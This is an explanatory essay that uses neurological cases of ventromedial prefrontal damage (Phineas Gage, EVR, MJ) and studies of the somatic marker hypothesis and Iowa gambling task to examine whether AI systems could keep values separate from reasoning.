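# What patients with damaged valuation circuits suggest about separating values from reasoning in AI

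## The question and the terms it needs

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, behind the forehead and above the eye sockets. People with damage there often keep their intelligence but lose much of their practical judgement, and can still choose badly after discussing a decision well. Neurologists have studied such patients for decades. Some writers on artificial intelligence now cite them because the cases seem relevant to whether the part of a machine that reasons should also hold its values, or whether engineers can put the two in separate parts.

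Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and the founder of Safe Superintelligence, described a case of this kind in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He had read about a man who lost his emotional processing to a stroke or an accident. The man remained articulate, solved little puzzles and seemed fine on tests, yet he needed hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. Patel suggested that the missing thing resembled a value function, the machine-learning term for an estimate, made partway through a task, of the reward still to come. Sutskever partly agreed. He said the counterpart of emotion "should be some kind of a value function thing", but he saw no great analogy because value functions did not play a prominent role in how people were training models. He later suggested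 that emotions might modulate the human value function in a way that evolution hard-coded, and that people might need this to be effective in the world. Treating emotion as the estimate is different from treating it as something that adjusts the estimate, and Sutskever did not rule out either idea in the interview.

Sutskever also set limits on the comparison. He expected value functions to make training more efficient, but thought developers could get the same results without them, only more slowly. He thought the deeper fault of current models was that they generalise much worse than people do. He left open whether a model might acquire whatever the man had lost through pre-training, the initial training on enormous amounts of text.

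*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a commentary posted on the day of the interview, suggests that his retelling of the anecdote may not be entirely accurate. It raises the questions of whether the man lost all emotion or only much of it, and whether the injury spared the structures that serve thinking. Both are questions for the clinical record, which is much more detailed than the story about the socks.

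Patients like this man suggest two opposite lessons for AI. One is to keep values and reasoning together. *Alignment as Neural Integration*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, bases this lesson on the neurologist Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that bodily feelings, or the brain's simulation of them, tag options as good or bad. The essay argues that vmPFC patients can analyse their options but cannot weight them because the tags are missing. In a healthy brain, it says, emotional signals help form a plan from the start rather than only vetting a finished one. It argues that because current AI gets its values late, through "bolted-on" training and instructions, those values will probably give way under adversarial prompts and degrade in unfamiliar situations. It calls for systems in which human value signals shape the internal processing throughout.

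The other lesson also starts from the clinical fact that an injury can take away judgement and leave intelligence intact. The two must therefore rest on partly different machinery, so engineers could perhaps build them as separate parts and inspect or repair one without disturbing the other. In *Toward Stable Value Alignment*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) present such a design, an independent value module that runs beside a language model whose parameters stay fixed. They cite moral psychology for the idea that people apply stable criteria across contexts, and they worry that values mixed into a model's general internal activity will shift unpredictably with the task. They did not base the design on evidence from brain injury.

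The two camps are closer than they look. The essay argues that value signals should operate throughout generation, and Chen and colleagues' module updates its guidance at every step. How far the camps disagree depends on what "values" and "separate" mean, and writers on both sides use both words loosely.

### Reward, policy, value function, reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat to introduce reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error on a score. The target is 70°F. At each step (each minute, for example), the thermostat receives a *reward* of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each situation. A sensible policy switches the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. At the start, the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly.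 Over many rounds, training makes the choices that led to reward more likely.

Now suppose the room gains a degree a minute with the heater on and loses one with it off. A room at 65°F and a room at 60°F both earn nothing at this moment. Over the next ten minutes, under the sensible policy, the warmer room will earn 8 and the colder one 3. Those totals are the values of the two situations, and a *value function* is whatever estimates them in advance. In symbols:

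$$V(s_t)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r_k \,\Big|\, s_t\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$, $r_k$ is the reward at time $k$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the ways events could go. The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. The totals of 8 and 3 use $\gamma = 1$ and include only the first ten minutes.

A value function also depends on the policy and the reward. If the policy never turns the heater on, both rooms have a value of 0. The reward determines what counts as success, and the value function only predicts it. If the thermostat is rewarded for reaching 95°F, a good value function will accurately estimate progress towards a stifling room.

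The thermostat's reward rule is easy to write down, but a rule for comfort is harder. Engineers can instead show the residents records of two evenings, ask which was more comfortable, and train a network to predict their choices. This network is a *reward model*, and its score replaces the written rule. When developers train a language model this way, the language model is the policy, and its answers to users' prompts take the place of the evenings. The reward model usually gives each complete answer one score. Lambert distinguishes a reward model, which judges how good a whole answer is, from a value function, which estimates how much reward remains from a given point.

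People who know the field well still confuse value functions with reward functions when they discuss the brain. Late in the interview, Patel described the brainstem as issuing directives that the cortex carries out, and said he did not know whether to call this a value function or a reward function. The difference would matter a great deal to a patient. Someone who had lost the reward function would no longer care how things turned out, while someone who had lost only the value function would care as much as before but fail to see the bad outcome coming.

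Sutskever illustrated value functions with chess. A player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong and can learn from it without finishing the game. In the simple way of training reasoning models, the model may take many thousands of steps before a grader scores its final solution, and that single score is the training signal for every step. With a value function, a model that gives up on an approach after a thousand steps could immediately get a signal about the decision that led it there.

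His remark that value functions play a small part in current practice still largely holds a year later. One standard training method, PPO (proximal policy optimization), does use a value function, which is an extra copy of the language model that predicts the future reward at each token, or word fragment. A rival method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), replaces the value function by sampling several answers to the same prompt and rating each against the rest of the group. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this substitution as a common recipe.

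The evidence for the claim about efficiency is mixed. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compares the two methods and finds that the learned value function helps at small compute budgets, even after counting the compute used to train it. At large budgets, GRPO matches PPO with less compute. The value function becomes more worthwhile when each attempt uses a lot of resources, as it does when the model works as an agent that needs software tools and test environments. The experiments on language models used a single starting model in each setting, so the budget at which GRPO becomes more efficient could well differ for other models. So far, "the same, only more slowly" is right for some training runs but overstates the benefit of value functions for others.

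### Three meanings of "value"

Value can mean the worth of an option to a chooser, such as how much a resident would pay to have the heater on tonight. Neuroscientists usually measure value in this sense. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a proposal to train AI on brain recordings, summarises work that treats the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) as a general valuation node, which encodes the worth of the things around a person. It links the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), the frontal cortex just above the eyes, to what people will pay in a transaction. The medial part of the OFC belongs to the vmPFC, so the two literatures overlap. This kind of worth changes with the chooser's state. For example, the resident will pay less for heat after a hot bath.

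In the technical sense, value is expected future reward, such as the 8 and the 3 for the two rooms. It is a prediction that depends on a reward rule and a policy, and it can be correct without anyone wanting anything, so even a thermostat can have a value function.

Values, in the plural, are what a person or system cares about, including moral commitments. The household may care about comfort, thrift, and not burning more gas than its fair share. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formally defines a value as a name together with a function that measures how well any given thing accords with it. It defines an agent's value system as a ranking of things, produced by combining the separate values according to their importance to that agent. Two households could agree exactly on how each evening scores for comfort and thrift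 but still rank the evenings differently because they give those values different importance.

Values in the third sense can be turned into value in the second. Somebody has to decide how much each value matters and turn the resulting ranking into a score. That score can then serve as a reward, and a value function can learn to predict it. Each step takes work and can go wrong, and the argument "the vmPFC computes value, so values live in the vmPFC" leaves out all of them. A brain region may track precisely what a snack is worth to someone and have little to do with whether that person keeps promises.

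### Four ways of being separate

Values and reasoning are *separable by damage* if an injury can remove one and spare the other, a pattern neurologists call a dissociation. The classic example is the patient known as EVR, who still scored high on intelligence tests after brain surgery but could no longer manage his work or money. Researchers can test for the same pattern in an artificial network by switching off parts of it.

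Values and reasoning can be *separate in training*, when one trains the other. The standard case is a reward model that scores a language model's answers during training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that reward learning is decoupled from policy learning and can proceed on its own schedule. Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, proposes a similar arrangement in the brain. In his theory, described in the Asterisk magazine essay *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a mostly hardwired steering subsystem in the hypothalamus and brainstem supplies the training signals for a learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex.

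Values and reasoning can be *separate at run time*, meaning that they are distinct components that both operate while the system is in use. An example is the value module that Chen and colleagues attached to a fixed language model.

Values and reasoning can also be *separate in representation*, meaning that different neurons or patterns of activity within one network carry them. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) reports a small set of "value neurons" inside language models whose activity predicts how much reward the model can expect from its current state.

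None of these guarantees the others. When a chatbot is trained with the help of a reward model, values and reasoning are separate in training. The language model then normally answers alone, so there is only one component at run time. If the company instead keeps the reward model running to pick the best of several drafts, which Lambert lists among the ordinary uses of reward models, the same two unchanged networks are separate at run time too.

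The value neurons that Xu and colleagues found are distinct representations in a system with only one component. Their location does not show whether the model could still reason without them. Finding out would require switching them off and testing both valuation and reasoning.

The module of Chen and colleagues is a separate component, but it takes its input from the internal activity of the accompanying language model. The language model can still write with the module switched off, but switching off the language model leaves the module without input.

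Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) provide evidence about whether an injury can impair valuation while sparing reasoning. In Byrnes's theory, as Asterisk presents it, the neocortex, which includes the vmPFC, belongs to the learning subsystem. An injury there would damage the learner and leave the source of its training signals intact. The patients could therefore show a clean dissociation between valuation and reasoning without showing anything about a division between the learner and that source.

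Sutskever's comparison has this problem too. In the methods he was describing, a value function aids training by helping to work out which steps deserve credit, and a model without one may learn more slowly. The man with the socks had lost something he needed when choosing, so the choice itself was slow, and no learning was involved.

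## What the patients keep and what they lose

Clinical accounts of these patients usually begin with Phineas Gage, the 25-year-old foreman of a railway gang in Vermont. On 13 September 1848, an accidental explosion drove an iron rod more than a metre long in under his left cheekbone and out through the top of his skull. Gage lived for another eleven and a half years, but the railway contractors would not take him back as foreman because, as his physician John Harlow explained in 1868, he had become fitful, profane and impatient with advice, and he abandoned his plans as soon as he had made them.

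Nearly everything known about the change in Gage comes from Harlow's summary, which is fewer than 200 words long. In *Phineas Gage* (2008), the psychologist Malcolm Macmillan counts only four primary sources on the case. Later writers described Gage as a violent drunk who drifted between fairgrounds, but Macmillan finds little support for this in those sources. Gage did exhibit himself for a time, but he also worked for about 18 months at a livery stable and then drove stagecoaches in Chile for years. There he probably worked 13-hour days on poor roads and collected fares from passengers whose language he had not known when he arrived. Macmillan suspects that the routine helped Gage relearn some of what he had lost. *Neuroscience Education Begins With Good Science* (2022) assessed 25 journal articles on the case and found that 23 described a change of personality, while only four mentioned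 Gage's later work and fairly stable life.

The doctors who examined Gage also disagreed about him. Henry Bigelow, a Harvard surgeon, saw him about a year after the accident and declared him restored in body and mind. According to *Phineas among the Phrenologists* (Barker, 1995), American physicians widely believed until 1868 that Gage was mentally intact. Harlow leaned towards phrenology, which gave each mental faculty its own place in the brain, and Bigelow opposed such ideas, so both men may have seen what they expected.

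Nobody examined Gage's brain after his death, so researchers have had to work from his skull. A 1994 reconstruction by Hanna Damasio and colleagues placed damage in the vmPFC on both sides, but later scans of the skull suggested damage on the left only. Because both his injury and his behaviour are so uncertain, Gage's case alone can support very little.

### EVR

Neurologists know far more about the patient EVR. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio published his case in 1985, and Damasio retold it at length in *Descartes' Error* (1994), calling him Elliot. EVR worked for a business firm and was a good husband and father. Then he developed severe headaches and began to neglect his work. A tumour the size of a small orange had grown up from above his nasal cavities and was pressing on both frontal lobes. Surgeons removed it and the frontal tissue it had damaged.

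EVR recovered physically, but he could no longer do his job. He needed prompting to get started in the morning. When he had a client's documents to sort, he might spend the whole day reading one of them, carefully and intelligently. Or he might spend an afternoon considering whether to sort by date, size or relevance. The firm dismissed him, and so did later employers.

His private decisions showed the same pattern. *Economic and social values in the brain* (2023), a review of studies of vmPFC damage, quotes the 1985 report on how he tried to choose a restaurant. He discussed each one's seating plan, menu, atmosphere and management, drove to each to see how busy it was, and after hours still could not choose. Yet he readily went into a home-building partnership with a former coworker whom the company had fired, though family and friends warned him against it. He put in all his savings and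 went bankrupt. His marriage ended in divorce, as did a brief second one.

EVR did well on nearly every test that Damasio and his colleagues gave him. He scored average or above on each part of a standard intelligence test. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people sort cards by colour, shape or number and must notice when the examiner changes the rule. Many patients with frontal damage keep using the old rule, but EVR completed six categories in 70 sorts, which most such patients cannot do. He could estimate quantities from limited knowledge, such as the number of giraffes in New York City. His results on a standard personality inventory were also normal. Good results like these had led several professionals to conclude that his faculties were intact, and the authorities had refused him disability benefits. He got the benefits back after Damasio explained that brain damage had caused his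 failures.

Damasio eventually noticed that EVR described his own ruin without showing distress. After looking at pictures of burning houses and injured people in one session, he said that subjects that had once moved him strongly no longer produced any reaction, pleasant or unpleasant. Damasio summed up the condition as "to know but not to feel".

EVR closely resembles the man in Sutskever's anecdote, so his case helps with the two questions that the commentary on the interview raised. He seems to have lost much of his emotion but not all, since he kept a quiet sense of humour and, rarely, flared up in anger. It is less clear whether the injury spared the structures that serve thinking. His test scores suggest it did, but the damage went beyond the vmPFC. On the right side, it destroyed the white matter (connecting fibres) in the core of the frontal lobe, and much of the right frontal cortex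 no longer functioned.

Damasio later studied twelve patients with similar damage and found that all of them made poor decisions and had flat emotions. Larger groups of patients show other emotional changes too. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) lists irritability and low tolerance of frustration, along with blunted feeling, among the changes that reliably follow damage to this area on both sides of the brain.

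### Solving social problems in words

In a study published in 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Damasio used five tasks about social situations to test whether EVR behaved badly because he had forgotten how people are supposed to behave.

When asked for ways out of an awkward situation, such as having broken a spouse's flower pot, EVR thought of as many relevant solutions as the comparison group. When he described what a person might do in a tempting situation, such as after a bank teller had handed over too much money, he mentioned consequences without prompting more often than the comparison group. He was faultless at inventing the steps somebody could take to reach a social goal, such as making friends in a new neighbourhood. In a 30-item test with cartoons of people interacting, he picked the most likely next scene from three options as well as anyone else.

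The last task was a moral interview, with questions such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and why. Scoring depends on the kind of justification a person gives, from fear of punishment at the bottom to social contract and individual rights at the top. EVR's answers fell between the fourth and fifth of five stages. Only about 11 percent of middle-class American men reach the fifth by age 36.

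After producing a long list of workable options in one session, EVR smiled and added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!" Damasio concluded that EVR's reasoning failed late, at or near the point where he had to make a choice. Four of the tasks never required him to choose an action for himself. In life, other people also respond to what one does, which calls for a new decision, but the tasks stopped after one move. They also compressed events that would take days or years and presented nearly everything in language.

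The moral interview complicates this explanation, because it required EVR to make a choice, and he did. But the wife and the drug were part of a story, and his answer had no consequences for him. Perhaps he had trouble only with choices that he had to carry out and live with. Saver's tasks could not separate that possibility from Damasio's other suggestions, such as the lack of continuing exchange with other people.

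EVR may also have been unusually good at this kind of exercise. Schneider and Koenigs describe a 2017 experiment in which vmPFC patients had to solve open-ended problems, such as facing an angry friend at a party or having no money for a restaurant bill. The patients produced fewer valid options than the comparison groups. In an apartment-search experiment, vmPFC patients took longer than healthy people and came up with fewer feasible solutions. The common description of these patients as able to think of options but unable to choose among them therefore depends heavily on EVR's case.

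### MJ

A patient known as MJ had similar trouble with menus but did remarkably well when money was at stake. Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues examined him at age 59 for *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making following ventromedial prefrontal cortex damage* (2021). Twenty-nine years earlier, he had fallen on railings when someone attacked him, suffered a haemorrhage in the front of his brain and spent two weeks in a coma. Scans show damage only to the vmPFC, on both sides.

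MJ went back to work and kept a fairly demanding job. But he hugged people he did not know, showed little empathy, and could rage at his partner for an hour and then wonder why anyone was upset. He found it very hard to weigh options, especially when there were many, and could take more than half an hour to choose from a restaurant menu. His scores for general ability were average or better, and he performed normally on the card-sorting test and the Iowa gambling task, a card game with two losing and two winning decks. He was poor at remembering word lists and stories. Unlike EVR, he had normal mood and motivation.

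The experiment was a betting game of 160 rounds. In each round the player picked a red or a blue square and then staked £1, £2, £5, £10 or £20 on winning. Each colour had either a 70% or a 30% chance of winning. These chances changed without warning every 8 or 16 rounds, independently for each colour, so both could be at 70% or both at 30%.

A bet with stake $s$ and chance $p$ of winning gains $s(2p-1)$ on average. On a colour that wins 70% of the time, a £20 stake gains £8 on average and a £1 stake gains 40p. On a colour that wins 30% of the time, the same stakes lose £8 and 40p. Someone who picks colours no better than other people can therefore still end up with much more money by betting high when their colour is likely to win.

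MJ won £114, more than any of the 33 healthy controls, whose average was £13.97. He picked a winning colour in 57% of rounds and the controls in 52%, a difference that could be chance. But he did far better when he bet high, while most players did about equally well at every bet size.

To see what lay behind the bets, Manohar and colleagues estimated how much each player had learned to expect from each colour. They used a standard learning rule:

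$$Q \leftarrow Q+\alpha\,(R-Q)$$

$Q$ is the player's estimate for the colour just chosen, $R$ is 1 after a win and 0 after a loss, and the learning rate $\alpha$ determines how far one result moves the estimate. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, a win raises an estimate from 0.5 to 0.6. The rule correctly predicted 77% of colour choices. MJ's learning rate did not differ from other people's.

An ideal player would set the stake by the estimate for the chosen colour alone. Healthy controls bet more as that estimate rose, but they also tended to repeat the size of their last bet, and they bet less when the colour they had rejected looked good, although it had no effect on whether the chosen one won. MJ's bets followed the estimate for the chosen colour more closely than the controls' bets did. His previous bet influenced him less than theirs influenced them, but the rejected colour influenced him just as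 much.

The £114 is weaker evidence than this pattern. Someone who staked £10 on each of 160 tosses of a fair coin would typically finish about £100 up or down, so one man's high total in a single session could owe a lot to luck. Luck is less likely to explain why his stakes followed his chances round after round.

Manohar and colleagues also tested patients with damage on one side of the medial prefrontal cortex. They report 17 patients in the abstract and 16 in the results; the larger number may include MJ. Both biases were weaker in these patients than in the controls, and the patients' decisions are described in the abstract as more rational. But the patients did not profit from this. They bet more than the controls overall, their bets followed the chosen colour's value no more closely than the controls' bets did, and they won £8.24 on average. Nine of the 16 did not finish all the rounds,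 so the totals are not strictly comparable. MJ's damage was on both sides and, going by the published coordinates, lay more than two centimetres in front of the average position of theirs and about the same distance below it.

MJ showed no deficit in this game in the technical sense of value, which is expected future reward. He estimated rewards as well as healthy people did and made better use of his estimates. This fits poorly with Patel's suggestion that such patients have lost something like a value function. But the game had only two options, one currency and an answer within seconds, while a menu has many dishes that differ in several ways and have no agreed scores. That difference may explain why MJ could bet well but order dinner badly, though the experiment did not test this.

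### Four failures that need separate explanations

The problem in the restaurant stories is indecision. EVR and MJ kept comparing options long after most people would have stopped. Damasio suspected that EVR's cold reasoning gave every option about the same weight, which made the landscape he chose from "hopelessly flat". This would explain the hours of driving between restaurants.

A missing value signal explains slow choices better than poor ones. EVR committed everything he had to the home-building partnership, against advice, rather than hesitating between it and a safer investment. If all options had looked alike to him, his friends' warnings should have decided the matter, unless the warnings carried no weight either. The man in Sutskever's anecdote was both slow to choose socks and bad with money, and a single missing signal does not obviously account for both.

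Impulsiveness means acting before weighing the options, or taking a small reward now over a larger one later. MJ's hugging of strangers and EVR's habit of dropping a task for something more interesting both look impulsive, but spending hours choosing a restaurant looks like the opposite. Laboratory results are mixed and don't point to a general trait of recklessness. *Economic and social values in the brain* cites five studies in which vmPFC patients gave up more than other people to avoid waiting, and two that found no difference. On risk, it cites five studies in which patients gambled more, two that found no effect, one in which they took more risks with losses and fewer with gains, and one in which they took more risks only when they saw results as they went along.

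Some patients also know what to do but do not do it. The neurologist Richard Brickner described one in 1932, a New York stockbroker he called patient A. After surgeons removed a tumour and large parts of both his frontal lobes, he stayed at home planning his return to work but never carried out even the simplest of his plans. Unlike EVR in front of the restaurants, he had decided what to do. His damage was wider than EVR's, so his failure to act may have come from damage outside the vmPFC.

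A patient can have several of these failures at once, as EVR did. But being unable to rank the options, ranking them wrongly, and never acting on the ranking each need a different explanation.

### What a dissociation licenses

EVR's case is a single dissociation, because he lost his practical judgement but kept his intelligence. This suggests that practical judgement depends on something that intelligence tests do not measure. Another possible explanation is that running a life is harder than passing the tests, so a mild general loss would appear only in the harder activity.

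A double dissociation helps to rule out the possibility that one ability is just a harder version of the other. Damasio defines it as a pair of results in which damage at one site causes one disturbance but not another, and damage at a second site does the reverse. Schneider and Koenigs cite a study of 344 people that comes close to this pattern. Poor performance on the Iowa gambling task was associated mainly with damage to the vmPFC, while poor performance on tests of planning and mental control was associated with damage to the upper outer part of the frontal lobes and to the anterior cingulate cortex. The separation is imperfect because other studies have found that damage to the upper outer part can also impair performance on the gambling task.

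Even a perfect double dissociation would show only that two abilities do not depend on all the same tissue. It would not show what the tissue does, or whether the two abilities work independently in a healthy brain. If the wire between a thermostat and its heater is cut, the room goes cold, but the thermostat still reads the temperature correctly. The wire is necessary for heating, but it stores neither the target temperature nor the rule for reaching it.

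An injury can disable distant regions of the brain by cutting their connections, even though a scan shows a hole in only one place. Van Horn, Irimia and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping Connectivity Damage in the Case of Phineas Gage*, modelled the damage that the iron rod would have done to the white matter. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* identifies three networks that Gage probably lost in part, including the tract that links the orbitofrontal cortex to temporal regions involved in memory and emotion. EVR also lost white matter, so that injury may have had distant effects too. In MJ's case, Manohar and colleagues acknowledge that a blow to the head can do widespread microscopic damage that no scan reveals.

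Most of the evidence comes from very few people. Schneider and Koenigs map the injuries of eight patient groups, each with between five and ten members. The famous individuals are not a random sample either. Damasio describes EVR as an especially pure example of the condition, and a patient who had also lost his memory would not have become famous as one. Cases like his prove that judgement can be impaired while intelligence is spared, but they don't show how often vmPFC damage leaves intelligence intact.

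Researchers group together patients whose injuries have different causes. Tumours that grow from the base of the skull tend to damage both sides. Burst blood vessels often leave damage on one side and further back, while head injuries cause scattered damage. The vmPFC has no sharp borders, and two patients in the same group may share only part of their damage. One comparison that Schneider and Koenigs cite found that the cause of the injury made no difference on four tests of frontal function, but other studies have found differences.

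The brain also changes after an injury, and sometimes before surgery. A slow-growing tumour gives neighbouring tissue time to take over, though Damasio describes EVR's as fast-growing. *Economic and social values in the brain* suggests that other regions, including the ventral striatum, a reward area deep in the brain, may make up for a damaged vmPFC when patients choose between simple options. MJ had 29 years to adapt before he placed his bets. His success shows that a person can bet well without most of the vmPFC, but healthy people may still rely on theirs when they bet.

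## The somatic marker hypothesis and its tests

Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis proposes that patients like EVR can no longer draw on their emotional history when they choose. The hypothesis is more specific than the general idea that emotion helps reasoning, which people often cite it for. In *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, Damasio (1996) set it out as several claims, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

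Suppose a woman once lost money to a charming business partner and felt sick about it for weeks. Damasio claims that the vmPFC holds a lasting link between that kind of situation and the bodily state it caused. Other parts of the cortex store the facts about the partner, and the sick feeling doesn't have to be stored because the body can produce it again.

When another charming partner proposes a deal, the vmPFC uses the link to bring the feeling back. Damasio describes two ways this can happen. In the *body loop*, the vmPFC acts through structures such as the amygdala to change the heart, gut and skin, and the brain senses the change. In the *as-if loop*, the vmPFC signals directly to the brain areas that sense the body, and they take on the pattern that the bodily change would have caused. Damasio thought the body loop evolved first but that people may now use it less often than the as-if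 loop.

The revived state marks the deal as bad. The woman may notice it as a gut feeling, or it may bias her without her noticing. Either way, it rules out some options early, leaving her fewer to compare by reasoning. In 1997, Damasio's group at the University of Iowa added the bolder claim that unnoticed markers steer people towards good choices before they consciously know which are good.

Damasio claims that the patients decide badly because they have lost these markers. They can recall the facts about the last partner, but doing so no longer brings back the feeling. All the options then look nearly equal, and they have to reason through each one, which is slow and prone to error. Damasio called random and impulsive choice "a related pattern", but he did not explain how the same loss could produce both this pattern and slow reasoning.

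His group first tested whether the patients still reacted physically to emotional pictures. Sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better, so passing a small current across the fingers or palm gives a rough measure of arousal. The researchers showed people neutral pictures, such as landscapes, and disturbing ones, such as mutilated bodies. Healthy people and people with brain damage elsewhere responded to the disturbing pictures. The vmPFC patients did not, although they responded normally to loud noises and deep breaths. Their sweat glands evidently worked, but the patients had lost the response to what a picture meant.

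Two details limit this result. Damasio's group tested only vmPFC patients who already had trouble making decisions, so the experiment could not show whether people with the same damage but no such trouble respond normally. *The somatic marker hypothesis*, a critical review by Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), also reports that the patients' responses improved when the experimenters told them to look carefully, so inattention or lack of interest may explain part of the missing response.

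### The Iowa gambling task

EVR had passed nearly every test Damasio's group could find, so the group devised a new one. The player starts with a $2,000 loan of play money and draws cards, one at a time, from four decks. Each card from deck A or B pays $100, and each card from deck C or D pays $50. Some cards also carry a penalty, which the player discovers only after turning the card over. The game ends after 100 cards, but the player does not know that.

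A player who draws ten cards from deck A or B wins $1,000 and loses $1,250, a net loss of $25 a card. Ten cards from deck C or D bring in $500 and lose $250, a net gain of $25 a card. In every ten cards, decks A and C have five penalties each, while B and D have a single large one.

Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, list the first ten cards of each deck in order. Adding them up gives the running total for someone who draws from one deck only:

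| Cards drawn | Deck A (bad) | Deck B (bad) | Deck C (good) | Deck D (good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $200 | $200 | $100 | $100 |
| 4 | $250 | $400 | $150 | $200 |
| 5 | $50 | $500 | $150 | $250 |
| 8 | $150 | $800 | $250 | $400 |
| 9 | $0 | −$350 | $250 | $450 |
| 10 | −$250 | −$250 | $250 | $250 |

After four cards from each deck, both bad decks are ahead of both good ones. Deck A falls behind on the fifth card. Deck B stays well ahead until the ninth, which costs $1,250. A player who prefers deck B after seeing eight of its cards is following the evidence, and has to give up that preference once the ninth card changes the evidence.

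In *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) gave the game to six vmPFC patients and 44 healthy people. The healthy players tried all the decks, gradually shifted to C and D, and had settled on them by about halfway through. The patients kept preferring A and B until they had lost the whole loan and needed to borrow more. EVR took the test several times and did not improve.

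To test whether the patients had done badly because they were greedy for rewards or indifferent to penalties, the Iowa group built a version of the task in which the good decks carried large immediate penalties and still larger rewards later. Either trait should have helped the patients here, but they did badly again. The group concluded that the patients were guided only by immediate prospects, and called the condition "myopia for the future".

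That description does not fit the game very well. *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (Maia and McClelland, 2004) points out that no card has a delayed consequence. Any penalty arrives with the reward, so each draw from deck B risks an immediate loss of $1,250. Someone who cared only about the next card could still play well.

Healthy players are not especially far-sighted either. Chiu and colleagues reanalysed the choices of 20 healthy students who had played the standard game. On average, the students took only 59 of their 100 cards from the good decks. They drew 27 from deck B and 14 from deck A, although the two decks lose the same amount in the long run, and they drew from B about as often as from a good deck. If markers reflected long-run results, the students should have avoided A and B equally. They seem to have disliked frequent losses more than large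 ones.

### Skin conductance before a choice

The main physiological evidence for somatic markers comes from the few seconds before a player picks a card. In *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes Following Damage to Prefrontal Cortex* (1996), the Iowa group recorded skin conductance in seven patients with prefrontal damage and 12 healthy people while they played the game. Both groups responded after winning or losing money. As the game went on, the healthy players also began to respond before choosing, and more strongly when they were about to draw from a bad deck. The patients never developed these anticipatory responses. Damasio interpreted the healthy players' anticipatory responses as an early alarm that the vmPFC sets off.

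He also considered the opposite interpretation, in which players work out that a deck is bad and then sweat because they know it. *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1997) was meant to decide between the two. The researchers tested ten healthy people and six vmPFC patients, stopping the game after 20 cards and then after every ten to ask players for everything they knew about the game and how they felt about it. Judging by their answers, the average healthy player had a hunch about the decks by card 50 and could explain it by card 80. About three of the ten never could explain it, yet they played normally. The researchers reported that healthy players had begun to sweat before bad choices, and to avoid them, before they had even a hunch.

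Three of the six patients reached the stage of explaining which decks were good, but they kept choosing the bad ones and showed no anticipatory response. Bechara and colleagues concluded that without unconscious biases, knowledge may not be enough to produce good choices. This laboratory result parallels EVR's remark that he still would not know what to do.

The claim that the body reacts before the player knows anything was weakly supported from the start. Fernie and Tunney (2013) note in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge but not differential somatic activity* that the difference in anticipatory sweating between good and bad decks never reached statistical significance in the 1997 experiment.

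### What players know, and when they know it

Maia and McClelland suspected that vague questions had produced vague answers. A player may keep a tentative idea back when an experimenter asks only what is going on. They therefore gave 20 students a detailed questionnaire at the same points in the game. The students rated each deck, named the one they would choose if they had to stay with it, and estimated its average result. They also estimated what a card from each deck paid, how many cards in ten carried a penalty and how large the average penalty was. From these answers, Maia and McClelland calculated what each student ought to expect from a card:

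$$\text{expected result}=\text{win}-\frac{\text{penalties in ten cards}}{10}\times\text{average penalty}$$

A student who had understood deck B perfectly would get $100 - \tfrac{1}{10}\times 1250 = -25$ dollars.

Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of a good choice. The Iowa group had counted any card from A or B as a bad choice, even early on, when those decks were winning. Maia and McClelland judged each choice by the results the student had seen so far.

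At every interruption, including the one after only 20 cards, most students knew which decks had done best so far. Nearly everyone who was choosing well could give figures that justified the choice. Of the exceptions, one had been choosing more or less at random, and another gave figures that didn't justify her choice but could explain it in words. The students generally reported the right strategy more reliably than they followed it.

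The detailed questions might have taught the students something. Another 20 students, who answered only the original questions, took an average of 59 cards from the good decks, compared with 64 in the group given the questionnaire. That difference could be chance. Chiu and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire turned some students against deck B, but in their own comparison the groups did not differ significantly on any single deck.

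The experiment shows that players have enough conscious knowledge to explain their good choices, but Maia and McClelland acknowledge that it does not show players use that knowledge. They also did not measure skin conductance or test any patients.

In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), the Iowa group replied that the hypothesis is about emotion and does not depend on players being ignorant of the facts about the decks. They argued that being aware of a marker is different from knowing those facts, and that a marker can help a player who already knows them. This is consistent with Damasio's 1996 account, which allowed for both conscious and unconscious markers. But according to the title of the 1997 paper, people make good decisions before they know how, and the 2005 defense no longer depends on that claim. Dunn and colleagues call this a retreat that makes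 the hypothesis hard to distinguish from other theories of decision-making.

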